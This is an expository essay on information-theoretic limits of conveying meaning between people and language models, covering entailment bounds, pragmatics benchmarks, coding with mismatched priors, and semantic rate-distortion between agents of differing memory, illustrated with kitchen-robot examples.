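What people leave out of text is also evidence about meaning. After "I have two cats", hardly anyone adds "I have a cat", because the first sentence already entails it. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that if speakers always avoid such redundancy, a perfect model's probabilities for pairs of sentences reveal which sentences entail which. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to real models, including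 Llama 2. The test detected entailment well above chance on several broad collections of sentence pairs, but usually with the sign reversed: a sentence entailed by the previous one was more probable, not less. People repeat themselves more than the theory assumes. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce well under 0.01%. The models had still learned something about meaning from text alone.

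### A ceiling for any reader

Cheng and Cotterell ask how well anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning from a single utterance. They write M for the meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, which is everything else: who is talking, where they are, and what they said earlier. Context affects both what the speaker wants to convey and how she words it. A reader who has the words but not the context faces an uncertainty of

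H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who has both the words and the context. I(M;C|U) is the information the context adds for someone who already has the words. Suppose there are eight cups on the shelf, the woman is equally likely to want any of them, and she asks for "the small blue one". Two cups fit, so her words leave 1 bit of uncertainty. If she and her listener were discussing one of the two a moment ago, the context makes clear which one she means, and the whole bit counts toward I(M;C|U). Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M|U,C) is usually small, because people mostly understand each other.

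Suppose a decoder guesses the meaning from a language model's activations. By the data processing inequality, these leave at least as much uncertainty as the words do, and Fano's inequality then limits p, the probability that the guess is right. With n possible meanings,

p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H(p)) / log₂(n − 1)

where H(p) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no question. Since p appears on both sides, one looks for the largest value that satisfies the formula. The ceiling applies even to a perfect learner with unlimited text.

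For the eight cups, H(M|U) is 1 and log₂ 7 is about 2.81, which gives a ceiling of about 0.86. But no reader can do better than 0.5, because the words give no reason to prefer one blue cup to the other. The bound is correct but loose, since Fano's inequality depends only on how much uncertainty is left and not on how it is distributed. It must also hold for a reader who is 86% sure of one cup, with the other 14% spread evenly over the remaining seven, because that reader also has 1 bit of uncertainty.

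### When meanings shade into each other

Fano's inequality requires a finite list of meanings, but a speaker describing a colour may have any of infinitely many shades in mind. Cheng and Cotterell therefore count a guess as correct if it falls within some distance ε of the intended shade. They fit as many reference points as possible into the colour space with at least 2ε between any two (a packing) and assign each shade to the nearest one. Fano's inequality then applies to the finite problem of guessing the reference point. They argue that anyone who guesses the shade to within ε must also get the reference point right, so the ceiling for reference points also holds for shades.

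This last step works for meanings that lie exactly on a reference point, but it can fail for meanings near the border between two. For example, on a line from 0 to 2, with ε = 0.5 and reference points at 0, 1 and 2, suppose the speaker is equally likely to mean 0.49 or 0.51 and her words don't indicate which. The two values belong to different reference points, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the calculated ceiling is about 0.77. But a reader who always answers 0.5 is within the permitted distance every time. The theorem for finite lists doesn't have this problem. The continuous version needs an extra condition on where the meanings lie, and without it, its ceilings are better read as estimates.

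### Invented languages, dropped pronouns and colour chips

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the bounds on artificial languages. One set of languages had ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen words. Ten of the words had a fixed meaning, while the meaning of the other five depended entirely on the context. The researchers controlled how much an utterance revealed by changing how often each kind of word occurred. Small neural networks trained to guess the meaning from the word alone always scored below the upper bound on accuracy. That bound can be well above the best achievable accuracy. When speakers use fixed words 40% of the time, the bound is about 66%, but the best possible reader is right 46% of the time (40% from the fixed words, plus one correct guess in ten on the rest).

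The first test on a natural language used Mandarin, in which a speaker can drop a pronoun that the listener can infer. "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 lines from a collection of television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, stated or dropped. The pronoun was dropped in 20.3% of them. They computed a ceiling of 0.93 or 0.94 (the paper gives both figures) on the accuracy of choosing the right pronoun out of 12. A simple rule that repeats a stated pronoun and otherwise guesses "I" scored 0.85.

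The researchers then ran lines from the collection through six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and trained small decoders on the activations. Three were trained on text only (Qwen-2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma 2) and three on images as well (Qwen-2.5 VL, LLaVA 1.5 and Gemma 3). None of the six models reached the ceiling or did much better than the simple rule.

That ceiling may be too low, however. Cheng and Cotterell calculated it as though an utterance had only 13 possible forms, the 12 pronouns or none, but the models read whole lines, which can contain other clues. A question about chewing gum, for instance, is more likely to concern "you" than "I". Counting such clues could only raise the ceiling. The models may also have performed poorly partly because each decoder received only the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on about 40,000 lines.

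For colours, Cheng and Cotterell used records of a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One player describes a target chip with a phrase such as "darkish red", and the other tries to click on it. They kept only the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, so the words and chips together were always enough to identify the target. The models received the words without the chips and had to place the colour in a three-dimensional space whose axes each run from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the ceiling was 0.70, and all six models scored below it.

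The border problem also affects the colour ceiling, which depends partly on the models themselves. People describe colours in too many ways for the researchers to measure H(M|U) by counting, so they trained a classifier on the models' activations and used its errors to estimate the remaining uncertainty. A poor classifier would overstate that uncertainty and make the ceiling too low. The game is still a clear example of context reducing how much people need to say, since those with the chips in front of them needed only a word or two.

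### One line on a slip of paper

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on forms without context learn "provably impoverished" representations of what speakers mean. But the theorem limits what a reader can recover from one utterance alone, not what a system has learned. A native speaker of Mandarin given only a single subtitle would face the same limit as the models. The three models that had learned from images gained little from it here, as one would expect, because no picture came with the line they had to interpret.

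An assistant usually has more than one line of text to work from. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of C, but a chat model reads that conversation along with the latest message. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists memory, tools and non-text inputs as other ways models can gain context. If S stands for all this side information, the relevant uncertainty is H(M|U,S), which is at most H(M|U) and often much less. Suppose the robot remembers that the woman picks the left of the two blue cups nine times out of ten. The remaining uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and the best possible accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The robot could remove the rest by using a camera or asking her.

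The same formula applies, with U and S together in place of U. If the woman is thinking of a remark her sister made at dinner and nobody told the robot about it, training cannot supply that part of the context.

Cheng and Cotterell describe their limits as intrinsic to language, but H(M|U) depends on who is talking to whom, because speakers adjust to their listeners. Characters in a television scene drop pronouns because they can see each other. Someone typing a request to a machine that cannot see the room can add a few words and write "the small blue cup on the left". The figures for subtitles and colour chips describe communication between people who could see the same things, so they may overstate how much is missing from a message written for a machine.

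### When the context is in the text

Most tests of whether models grasp implied meaning give the model a written description of the context along with the utterance. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes the situation. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he is ordering her to stop. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she means that she hasn't done hers. The question alone leaves a lot of uncertainty. A sentence of context removes most of it, since Arai and Ren kept only items for which at least four of five people chose the same interpretation from five options.

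On 400 hard items, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, against 88% for people. The researchers chose these items partly because models and people disagreed on them, so the comparison is harsh on the models. On the full set, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 82%. The models often erred by reading too much into the context. When an older sibling "confidently" offered to carry a younger one's shopping, people took it as a kind offer, while a model took it as mocking the younger one's strength.

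The strongest positive results are more recent. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice items in English and Mandarin, covering irony, indirect requests, jokes and other cases where people mean something beyond the literal words. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged about 93% in both languages. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions for the longer dialogues, which were adapted from two television comedies.

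| Longer dialogues | Native speakers | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| English humour | 66% | 78% |
| English irony | 85% | 95% |
| English hints (flouted rules of conversation) | 79% | 87% |
| Mandarin humour | 67% | 85% |
| Mandarin irony | 90% | 95% |
| Mandarin hints | 91% | 90% |

Gemini did better than the native speakers on five of the six sets. It may have seen some of the scripts in training, although Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes and replaced the characters' names to make them harder to recognise. Most of the other models did worse than the native speakers, and all eight models did worse on the longer dialogues than on short items written for testing. When the models made mistakes, they chose the literal reading more often than people did.

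A model's size and prompt also affect how well it interprets implied meaning. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), larger models came closer than smaller ones to people's readings of implied meaning. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o did worse than people on irony until the prompt included the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how listeners work out what a speaker implies, which brought it up to human accuracy. The account added no information about the particular speaker or scene, so the model already had enough words and context to support the right answer but had not been making full use of them.

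Cheng and Cotterell suggest that models do well on such tests when the words themselves carry a lot of information about the meaning. A simpler explanation, which also fits their equation, is that whoever wrote the test item put the relevant part of the context, C, into the text, and so supplied the information in I(M;C|U). A kitchen robot has to pick out the relevant facts itself from what it sees and remembers, because nobody writes them down for it.

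## Coding when the two sides expect different messages

A robot that has to infer the context may expect different requests from the ones its owner is likely to make. This affects how the owner should word a request, because efficient codes give the shortest strings to the most probable messages and work only if both sides agree on which messages are probable.

Suppose the woman asks for coffee half the time, tea a quarter of the time, and juice and water an eighth of the time each. Call these probabilities P. Shannon's code gives the four drinks the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. The robot's prior, Q, swaps the probabilities of coffee and tea, so its codebook swaps 0 and 10. The robot therefore confuses her requests for coffee and tea, and three quarters of her requests go wrong, although P and Q never differ by more than a factor of 2. *Compression without a common prior* (Juba, Kalai and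 colleagues, 2011) describes a scheme with the same weakness, in which a speaker says the number n to mean the nth most likely thought. Even a slight difference between the priors may make every message wrong.

Information theorists long ago solved a similar-looking problem, in which both sides use the same wrong prior. If the woman and the robot both used the codebook for Q, her requests would take 2 bits on average instead of 1.75, but the robot would still decode every one correctly. The extra 0.25 bits is the relative entropy of P and Q, Σ P(m) log₂ (P(m)/Q(m)), where m runs over the messages. Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues (2014), in *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness*, stress that this older problem involves no confusion between sender and receiver. Confusion arises when they hold different priors and neither knows the other's.

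*Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (Haramaty and Sudan, 2012) illustrates the difficulty with films. Alice and Bob have ranked the same films, and no film's position differs by more than two places between the lists. Alice wants to tell Bob her favourite. It must be among Bob's top three, so he needs only log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to identify it. But Alice doesn't know which three films those are, only that they are among her top five.

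### A dictionary with several meanings per entry

Juba and colleagues found a way to communicate despite such differences. They assume that P and Q differ by at most a factor of α on any message, and that the sender knows α. If we write α as 2^Δ, then Δ measures the largest disagreement in bits. The two sides also share a dictionary that lists, for every possible message, a random string of one binary digit, another of two, another of three, and so on. There are only two strings of one digit, so each stands for a huge number of messages, while a long string stands for few.

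The sender sends the shortest of her message's strings for which that message is more than α² times as probable, under P, as any other message with the same string. The receiver looks up the string and picks the message listed there that is most probable under Q.

The factor is α² because the receiver might think her message α times less probable than she does, and a rival α times more probable. If p(m) > α² p(m′), then

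q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α p(m′) ≥ q(m′)

and the receiver is bound to prefer m.

In the kitchen, let α be 2, so the margin has to be more than 4. The woman wants her blue cup, which she gives a probability of 0.5. "The cup" could also mean the guest cup, which she gives 0.2. The ratio is only 2.5, and a robot whose prior gave the blue cup 0.25 and the guest cup 0.4 would bring the wrong one. "The blue one" could also mean the blue kettle, which she gives 0.05. That ratio is 10, so although the phrase is still ambiguous, no robot whose prior is within a factor of 2 of hers would choose the kettle.

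To see how long the strings get, take a message with a probability of 1/256, which would need 8 bits if the priors were the same, and let them differ by up to a factor of 4 (Δ = 2). Only messages with a probability of at least 1/4,096 can cause confusion, and there are fewer than 4,096 of them, because probabilities add up to 1. Twelve digits make 4,096 different strings, so on average less than one of these rivals shares the message's 12-digit string. Each further digit halves that number, and about two more are enough on average. Averaging over all messages gives an expected length of at most

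H(P) + 2Δ + 2

For a source with an entropy of 8 bits, this comes to 8 + 4 = 12 bits plus the constant, or 14 bits in total. That is shorter than a plain numbered list if there are a million possible messages, because the list would take 20 bits per message, but longer if there are only a thousand, because the list would then take 10.

### The price of not knowing the other's prior

Braverman and Juba (2018) proved in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* that the 2Δ is nearly unavoidable. In their argument, which resembles the film example, there are about α² possible messages, and the receiver has a shortlist of about α of them that includes the right one. Picking the right message from the shortlist takes only Δ bits. But the sender doesn't know the shortlist, so her string has to work for every shortlist the receiver might have, and this takes nearly 2Δ bits.

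If the two sides can accept a probability ε of error, H(P) + Δ + log₂(1/ε) + 1 bits are enough. Accepting 1% errors reduces the number of bits needed beyond H(P) from 22 to about 18 when the priors differ by a factor of about a thousand (Δ = 10), but doesn't reduce it when they are within a factor of 4.

These overheads apply to a single message sent in one direction. Braverman and Juba note that if the receiver can reply to tell the sender when to stop, the overhead falls to roughly the relative entropy, which is at most Δ. Over many messages, the receiver can also estimate the sender's prior by counting how often each message occurs, and ordinary compression then works. Conversation can therefore be more efficient than a one-off instruction, because it allows replies and many messages.

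### Where the dictionary comes from

The scheme requires both sides to share the same dictionary, with entries that are independent of what either side believes. Computer scientists call this shared randomness. Juba and colleagues compare it to a common language such as English. Haramaty and Sudan doubt that a real dictionary is independent of its users' beliefs, since those beliefs may well have shaped it. Independence matters because any fixed dictionary works for most pairs of priors but may fail for some, while a random one works for each pair with high probability.

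Haramaty and Sudan therefore looked for schemes without shared randomness. With N possible messages, they achieved an expected length within a constant factor of H(P) + Δ + log₂ log₂ N. The last term grows very slowly and is only about 4.3 for a million messages. It remained an open question whether the length has to depend on N at all.

Canonne and colleagues kept the random dictionary but let the two copies differ. If each digit in the receiver's copy is flipped with probability μ, the sender can use longer strings and the receiver can look for the nearest match. The length grows by a factor of slightly more than 1/(1 − H(μ)), so in this model a mismatched dictionary lengthens messages about as much as a noisy link with the same error rate. With 11% of digits flipped, the length roughly doubles, from 12 bits plus a constant to about 24 plus twice the constant.

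The two sides may also disagree about what the message is for. Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues (2018), in *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty*, consider a receiver who combines the sender's information with its own to answer a yes-or-no question, using a rule that the sender knows only approximately. For example, the woman might know who is coming to dinner, while the robot knows what is in the fridge and has to decide whether to go shopping. If k bits would be enough when she knows the robot's rule exactly, a constant multiple of k is enough when she knows it roughly, with a few more errors. This holds if the guest list is statistically independent of the contents of the fridge. Otherwise the bound is a multiple of k(1 + I), where I is the mutual information between what the two sides know. Some dependence on I is unavoidable. In one constructed case, a message that needs only one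 bit when the sender knows the rule exactly needs a number of bits proportional to the square root of the input's length when she knows it approximately.

Ghazi and colleagues proved that agreeing on the rule in advance can take far more communication than sending everything the sender knows. It can therefore be better for the two sides to work around a difference in context than to remove it.

*The Power of Shared Randomness in Uncertain Communication* (Ghazi and Sudan, 2017) shows that, in some cases, communication without shared randomness takes more bits as the inputs get longer, though the number grows extremely slowly. If the two sides share a random string, the overhead stays constant even when one side's copy has 49% of its bits flipped, but the bound on the message length is then 2,500 times what it would be with perfect copies.

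### Ambiguity as a saving

Juba and colleagues argue that ambiguity, which has puzzled many linguists, can make language more efficient. They quote Noam Chomsky's opposing view that it shows language to be "poorly designed for communicative efficiency". If no string can stand for two messages, even in different contexts, then a million messages need a million different strings, and some message needs at least 19 bits even when both sides are already certain that it is coming. A code that allows ambiguity can use a short string for whatever is likely at the moment. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, reach the same conclusion with a general argument that every efficient communication system will be ambiguous if context is informative about meaning.

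The scheme resembles speech in other ways. A researcher writing for close colleagues can choose a small α and leave much unsaid, while one writing for several disciplines needs a larger α and longer sentences. A refinement of the scheme also produces something like implied meaning. If a message has a short string that no other message shares, the refined dictionary drops the message's longer strings, so a listener who hears one of those can rule that message out. Juba and colleagues compare this to "You may step forward when your number is called". The listener infers that stepping forward earlier is forbidden, because otherwise the speaker would have used a simpler sentence.

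The resemblance explains why ambiguity can be useful, but it is not evidence that languages became ambiguous for this reason. Juba and colleagues also point out that their model treats all misreadings as equally bad. "You would be lucky to get him to work for you" can be read as praise or as an insult, and a careful writer would add words to prevent the wrong reading.

Ambiguity may also help when the two sides attach different meanings to the same words. Koçak, Park and Puranam (2021), in *Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI communication*, found this in computational models of communication, although ambiguity and semantic differences each cause problems on their own. They recommend that a machine start each new user with a moderately ambiguous code, and call this the "adaptive ambiguity" hypothesis.

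A small calculation suggests why the ambiguity should be moderate. If a robot is certain that "the good cup" means an intact one, it will always misread a user who means the guest cup, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A robot that starts by giving each reading a probability of one half is right half the time and can learn from the first correction, but at first it does worse than the certain robot with users who mean an intact cup. Starting with some ambiguity therefore helps only if users differ enough and the robot learns from them. *Signaling Under Uncertainty* (Brochhagen, 2020) also ties the benefit to repeated interaction, in a model where agents with no common prior about the context use ambiguous signals to adapt to each other. Both results come from models, so experiments would be needed to measure how much ambiguity helps real users.

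### Formulas for a channel that carries meaning

Instead of asking how many extra bits a difference in priors costs, one can ask how much meaning a link can carry given what each side knows. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Semantics-Empowered Communications*, a survey, give a formula for this semantic channel capacity, which they take from earlier work by Bao and colleagues. With M for the intended meaning, X for the message sent and Y for the message received, it is the largest value of

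I(X;Y) − H(M|X) + H̄ₛ(Y)

over all ways of putting meanings into messages. I(X;Y) is the mutual information across the link, and H(M|X) is the ambiguity left in the message. H̄ₛ(Y) is the average logical information in the received messages. To calculate it for one message, one takes the total probability of the situations in which the message is true, and then minus the logarithm of that. A statement that is true in a quarter of equally likely situations has 2 bits of logical information.

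According to Lu and colleagues, codes exist that make errors in meaning as rare as desired at any rate below this capacity, but this cannot be true of every link. Suppose the woman is equally likely to want any of eight cups, four descriptions fit two cups each, and the link is perfect. Then I(X;Y) is 2 bits, H(M|X) is 1 and H̄ₛ(Y) is 2, which gives a capacity of at least 3 bits. But four descriptions can carry at most 2 bits, so by the data processing inequality a listener with no other information cannot learn 3 bits about which cup she wants. The formula adds a logical quantity to statistical ones, and is more useful as a list of what helps and hurts communication than as a limit like Shannon's.

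It is also hard to apply. An engineer can measure I(X;Y) by comparing what went into a link with what came out, but measuring H(M|X) requires knowing what speakers meant. The logical term requires a list of possible situations and the rules the receiver uses to draw conclusions. Lu and colleagues note that such measures work for simple statements but are hard to extend to realistic ones. Logical information also gives an odd result for contradictions, which have infinite information because they are true in no situation.

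*Semantic Communication Through the Lens of Context-Dependent Channel Modeling* treats background knowledge as side information, which makes the effect of that knowledge easier to isolate. The paper assumes a noiseless link and defines context as whatever makes each message unambiguous. In the table, K is the knowledge both sides have, Kₛ is what only the sender knows, Kᵣ is what only the receiver knows, and U is the coded meaning from which the sender produces her words, X.

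| Who knows what | Rate at which meaning can get through | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the same | I(U;X\|K) | Capacity |
| The sender also knows Kₛ | I(U;X\|K) − I(U;Kₛ\|K) | Capacity |
| The receiver also knows Kᵣ | I(U;X\|K,Kᵣ) + I(U;Kᵣ\|K) | Achievable rate |
| Each knows something the other doesn't | I(U;X\|K,Kᵣ) + I(U;Kᵣ\|K) − I(U;Kₛ\|K) | Achievable rate |

Unlike a capacity, an achievable rate is one that some code reaches but another might beat.

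The paper's example of a sender who knows more is a mother talking to her small child. Her rate is reduced by I(U;Kₛ|K), which measures how far her coded meaning depends on things the child doesn't know. When the child talks to the mother, her extra knowledge is supposed to raise the rate, because she can understand speech that would baffle a stranger. But the added term is zero in the model, because the child chooses U using only the shared knowledge K, so U is independent of what only the mother knows once K is given. The gain would be real if the child's meaning depended on something the mother knows and the child doesn't consider when choosing words, such as a missed nap, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

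### A person and a language model

When a person types to a language model, each side has information that the other lacks. This case is the last row of the table, where the paper proves only an achievable rate. The paper assumes a noiseless link, which is realistic for written chat. It also assumes that context removes all ambiguity, but in chat some ambiguity often remains, and neither side has the joint probabilities that the formulas require.

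The results on differing priors fit better, first because they assume a shared dictionary, and a model trained on human text has learned roughly the same words and meanings as its users. However, this dictionary isn't random and independent of anyone's beliefs, and the copies don't match exactly. Research described in USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* found that people and language models attach different probabilities to words such as "likely". A policymaker might take such a word to mean a 60% chance when the system's own estimate is closer to 80%. In several cases, the older GPT-3.5 was closer to people than GPT-4 was. The researchers suggest on AIhub that people may interpret these words from context and experience, while models may average over conflicting uses in their training text. The models' estimates also often shifted when the prompt was in Chinese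 instead of English. Canonne and colleagues' result suggests that the sender can compensate for such mismatches by adding some redundancy, such as writing "likely (about 80%)".

Large differences in priors also add little to the length of a message, because the extra length grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between them. Suppose a user writes "order the usual", meaning a particular pizza. She gives that meaning a probability of 0.9, while a model that has never seen her orders gives it 1 in 1,000. The ratio is 900, so Δ is about 9.8 and the message needs about 20 extra bits. At 1 bit per character, that is about twenty characters of English, or four words. This is only a rough guide, because English is not Juba and colleagues' code, but adding "large mushroom pizza, thin crust" takes a similar number of words.

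However, the sender has to know that the extra words are needed. The theorem assumes she knows how far apart the priors can be, but people often misjudge this even with each other. For machines that can check whether a message arrived correctly, Juba and colleagues suggest starting with a small α and trying again with a larger one if the check fails. A user who sends a short prompt, reads the reply and then rewords the prompt does much the same, provided she can see the misunderstanding in the reply.

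The listener's side is harder to guarantee because finding the most probable message may require examining up to 1/q(m) candidates, which Braverman and Juba consider computationally prohibitive in general. A language model does not run this search, so it may miss the most probable reading even with suitable priors and a good dictionary.

When occasional errors are acceptable, Braverman and Juba's scheme needs only that the receiver never underestimates a message's probability by more than a factor of α. Overestimates can be any size, so the priors don't have to stay within a fixed factor of each other on every message. A model trained on varied human text probably meets this condition for most things people ask about, and a few lines of conversation can raise the probability of private matters that the training text never covered. But a receiver that lacks a concept gives it a probability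 of zero, so no finite α is large enough and a longer dictionary entry won't help.

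## Coding when one side lacks the other's distinctions

Two agents can share a language but distinguish different numbers of states in the world. Suppose a robot has a gas sensor that sorts an open bottle of milk into five states: good for days, about to turn, contaminated, sour but fit for baking, and rotten. A woman who goes by smell can distinguish only two. Milk fit for baking and rotten milk both smell sour to her, and milk in any of the other three states smells fine.

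Suppose the robot can send her one bit, with a light that turns green or red. When the milk smells fine, it could be in any of three states, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two of them must share a signal. If "about to turn" and "contaminated" share the red light, she can't tell whether to drink the milk today or pour it away. Telling all three states apart takes three signals, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

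Three signals are also enough, because the robot can give two of them a second meaning that applies only when the milk smells sour. The person can smell the milk, so she knows which meaning applies. If she had a cold and couldn't smell it, the robot would need five signals, or 2.32 bits.

A rougher count works without knowing which states go with which smell. Five states spread over two smells average 2.5 states per smell, so one smell must cover at least that many. To identify the state of every bottle on the spot, she therefore needs at least log₂ 5 − log₂ 2, or about 1.32 bits, on top of what she smells.

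### How memory limits what an agent can tell apart

The milk example takes both lists of states as given. In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) derives such lists from how much each agent can remember. An agent in this theory is a controller with a fixed number of memory states, or nodes. Each observation can move the controller to another node, and the current node sets the probabilities of its next action. A controller with one node has no memory, so its action probabilities never change. One with two nodes could remember whether an alarm has ever sounded, but not how many times.

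A history is the sequence of observations so far. Two histories fall into the same class for an agent if future observations would have the same probabilities after either one, under every controller of the agent's size. An agent with more memory has more controllers, any of which might reveal a difference between two histories. Its classes therefore subdivide those of an agent with less memory, as the robot's five states subdivide the two smells.

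If the sender has |Q_A| classes and the receiver has |Q_B|, Nixon's critical rate is

R_crit = log₂|Q_A| − log₂|Q_B|

in bits per step. Below this rate, at least one of the receiver's classes contains more of the sender's classes than there are messages, so the pigeonhole argument applies. As long as that class comes up with some fixed probability, the receiver will keep confusing situations that the sender tells apart. Messages can change the rule the receiver follows, but they can't give it more memory.

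Nixon measures the effect of such confusions as intent distortion, which adds up the differences between the agents' beliefs about the world, choices of action and expected rewards. Below the critical rate, the average distortion cannot reach zero. Above it, the theorem guarantees zero distortion in general only once the rate reaches log₂|Q_A|, which is enough for the sender to name its class.

### Wyner-Ziv coding

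The three-signal code for milk saves bits by relying on what the receiver already knows. In 1976, Wyner and Ziv worked out the general limits of this approach for a sender that cannot see this side information.

Suppose the robot measures the temperature of an oven as a whole number from 0 to 63, which takes 6 bits to send in full. If the woman can estimate the temperature to within one degree, the robot can send just the remainder after dividing the reading by 3, even without knowing her estimate. The remainder has three possible values and takes about 1.58 bits. If the reading is 41, the robot sends 2. If she has estimated 40, the reading must be 39, 40 or 41, which have remainders 0, 1 and 2, so she knows it is 41.

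Wyner and Ziv also allowed the receiver's reconstruction to be somewhat wrong. Let X be what the sender knows, Y what the receiver knows, and U the description that the sender chooses. The lowest possible rate is the smallest value of

I(X;U) − I(Y;U)

over all descriptions that keep the average distortion within the permitted limit. The subtracted term is the part of the description that the receiver could have supplied for itself. If no distortion is allowed, the rate is H(X|Y).

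In Nixon's setting, X is the sender's class and Y is the receiver's, so the rate is H(Q_A|Q_B). This rate, unlike the critical rate, depends on how often each class occurs. If nearly every bottle is good for days, the robot needs to send little information on average.

The worst case for H(Q_A|Q_B) is the logarithm of the largest number of sender classes within a single receiver class, which is 1.58 bits for the milk. Nixon calls the counting formula the worst case, but H(Q_A|Q_B) can exceed it. If the five states of milk are equally likely, H(Q_A|Q_B) is 0.6 × log₂ 3 + 0.4 × 1, or about 1.35 bits, slightly more than the 1.32 bits from counting.

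The two rates also seem to conflict when H(Q_A|Q_B) is the smaller. Nixon writes that communication below the critical rate fails "regardless of protocol design", yet proves that, under certain conditions, distortion shrinks towards zero at any rate above H(Q_A|Q_B). Both results can hold because they assume different delays. The pigeonhole proof concerns a receiver that uses each message as it arrives. The lower rate requires the sender to encode a long block of steps together, so the receiver learns what happened only after the block has ended. This delay is acceptable for a weekly report on the fridge, but not for someone about to drink the milk.

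### Tests in small simulated worlds

Nixon tested the theory in eight simulated environments. The main one is a chain of five positions where an agent chooses between two actions and receives one of five noisy observations at each step. The sender, with 16 memory nodes, distinguished 781 classes of history, while the receiver, with one node, distinguished 289. The critical rate is log₂(781/289), or about 1.43 bits per step, and distortion fell steeply above roughly that rate.

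Memory made a large difference. A second node raised the receiver's count from 289 to 774 and reduced the critical rate to 0.01 bits. The classes were also very uneven, with up to 43 sender classes inside one receiver class. A receiver that had to identify every class immediately would therefore need up to 5.4 bits (log₂ 43).

| Environment | Sender's classes | Receiver's classes | Critical rate, bits per step | Measured distortion |
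|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-position chain | 781 | 289 | 1.43 | Falls steeply near 1.4 bits |
| Tiger (which of two doors hides a tiger?) | 31 | 15 | 1.05 | Above 0.3 below the critical rate, under 0.02 at 3 bits |
| RockSample (a standard test with 257 states) | 40 | 7 | 2.5, rounded up to 3 | Above 0.73 below the critical rate, 0.52 above it |

In RockSample, much of the distortion remained even at rates above the critical rate. The lowest distortion fell to 0.17 when the receiver had two nodes instead of one, and to 0.11 with three, so the receiver's memory mattered more there than the extra bits.

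The agent's behaviour also affected the rate. When the agent in the chain acted at random, H(Q_A|Q_B) was 0.29 bits per step. When it followed nearly optimal rules, it kept returning to the same few situations, and the rate fell to 0.08. Nixon reports a reduction of up to 19-fold, but that compares 0.08 with the counting formula's 1.43 bits. Comparing random with nearly optimal behaviour gives a 3.6-fold reduction. The rates of 0.29 and 0.08 are calculated limits, and Nixon did not build a code that reached them.

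The code Nixon built needed far more bits than the critical rate when the permitted error was small. In a test that tightened the tolerance as histories grew longer, it needed 5, 8, 10 and 12 bits per step for histories of up to two, three, four and five observations, while the critical rates were between 0.43 and 2.29 bits. Numbering every possible history (there are 31, 156, 781 and 3,906) takes exactly as many bits as the code used, so at this accuracy the receiver's existing knowledge seems not to have reduced the number of bits needed.

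### Intermediaries, and the missing numbers for people

Nixon also considers a message that passes through agents of intermediate capacity. The total rate from A to B is at most the sum of the rates for the separate stages, if each stage is allowed an equal share of the final distortion. Suppose the woman's son can tell three kinds of milk apart, and his classes fit between hers and the robot's. The counting formula gives log₂(5/3), or 0.74 bits, from the robot to the son and log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, from the son to the woman. The sum is 1.32 bits, the same as for a direct message.

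Nixon suggests that people could oversee a powerful AI through a series of intermediate systems. The theorem gives an upper bound on the number of bits this would require, but doesn't show that it would require fewer than a direct link. An intermediary may still be useful, for instance because two small translations are easier to design than one large one.

Nobody has calculated a critical rate for a real person and a real AI model. That would require counting the classes each can distinguish, and Nixon calls this count the main open problem in applying the theory. The number of memory nodes may also be a poor measure of how people and language models differ, since both have a lot of memory but organise it differently. Nixon expects other measures of capacity to produce a similar threshold, as long as more capacity always divides the same histories more finely.

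That condition is demanding. The main theorems assume that both agents see the same history, or that one sees a degraded copy of what the other sees, so that one set of classes fits inside the other. They don't cover cases where each agent can make distinctions the other can't, such as when only the woman can feel that a cup is hot and only the robot can read the maker's mark. Researchers studying natural latents look for conditions under which one agent's concepts can be expressed in another's, without assuming that either agent sees everything the other does.

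Nixon also applies the theory to the one-bit preference labels that people give to train models, and predicts that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the critical rate. But the theorem concerns messages sent by the agent with more distinctions, which Nixon takes to be the model, whereas the labels go from the person to the model. If the person's classes were coarser versions of the model's, the model could work out the person's class without a message. It would need the labels to learn what the person wants, which is a different quantity.

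### Facts that follow from other facts

Differences in vocabulary also matter when agents exchange stored facts. *Semantic Channel Theory* (Xu, 2026) studies agents that hold different collections of facts but share rules of deduction. A receiver can reconstruct only what its own vocabulary can express, so some meaning may be lost even over a noiseless link. But it can deduce some facts itself, so the sender can transmit fewer bits.

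Four places on a map form 12 ordered pairs. For each pair, a sender can report whether a one-way link runs directly from the first place to the second, and whether there is any path in that direction, directly or through other places. Reporting both takes 24 yes/no answers. If the receiver can work out the paths from the links, the sender needs to send only the 12 answers about links.

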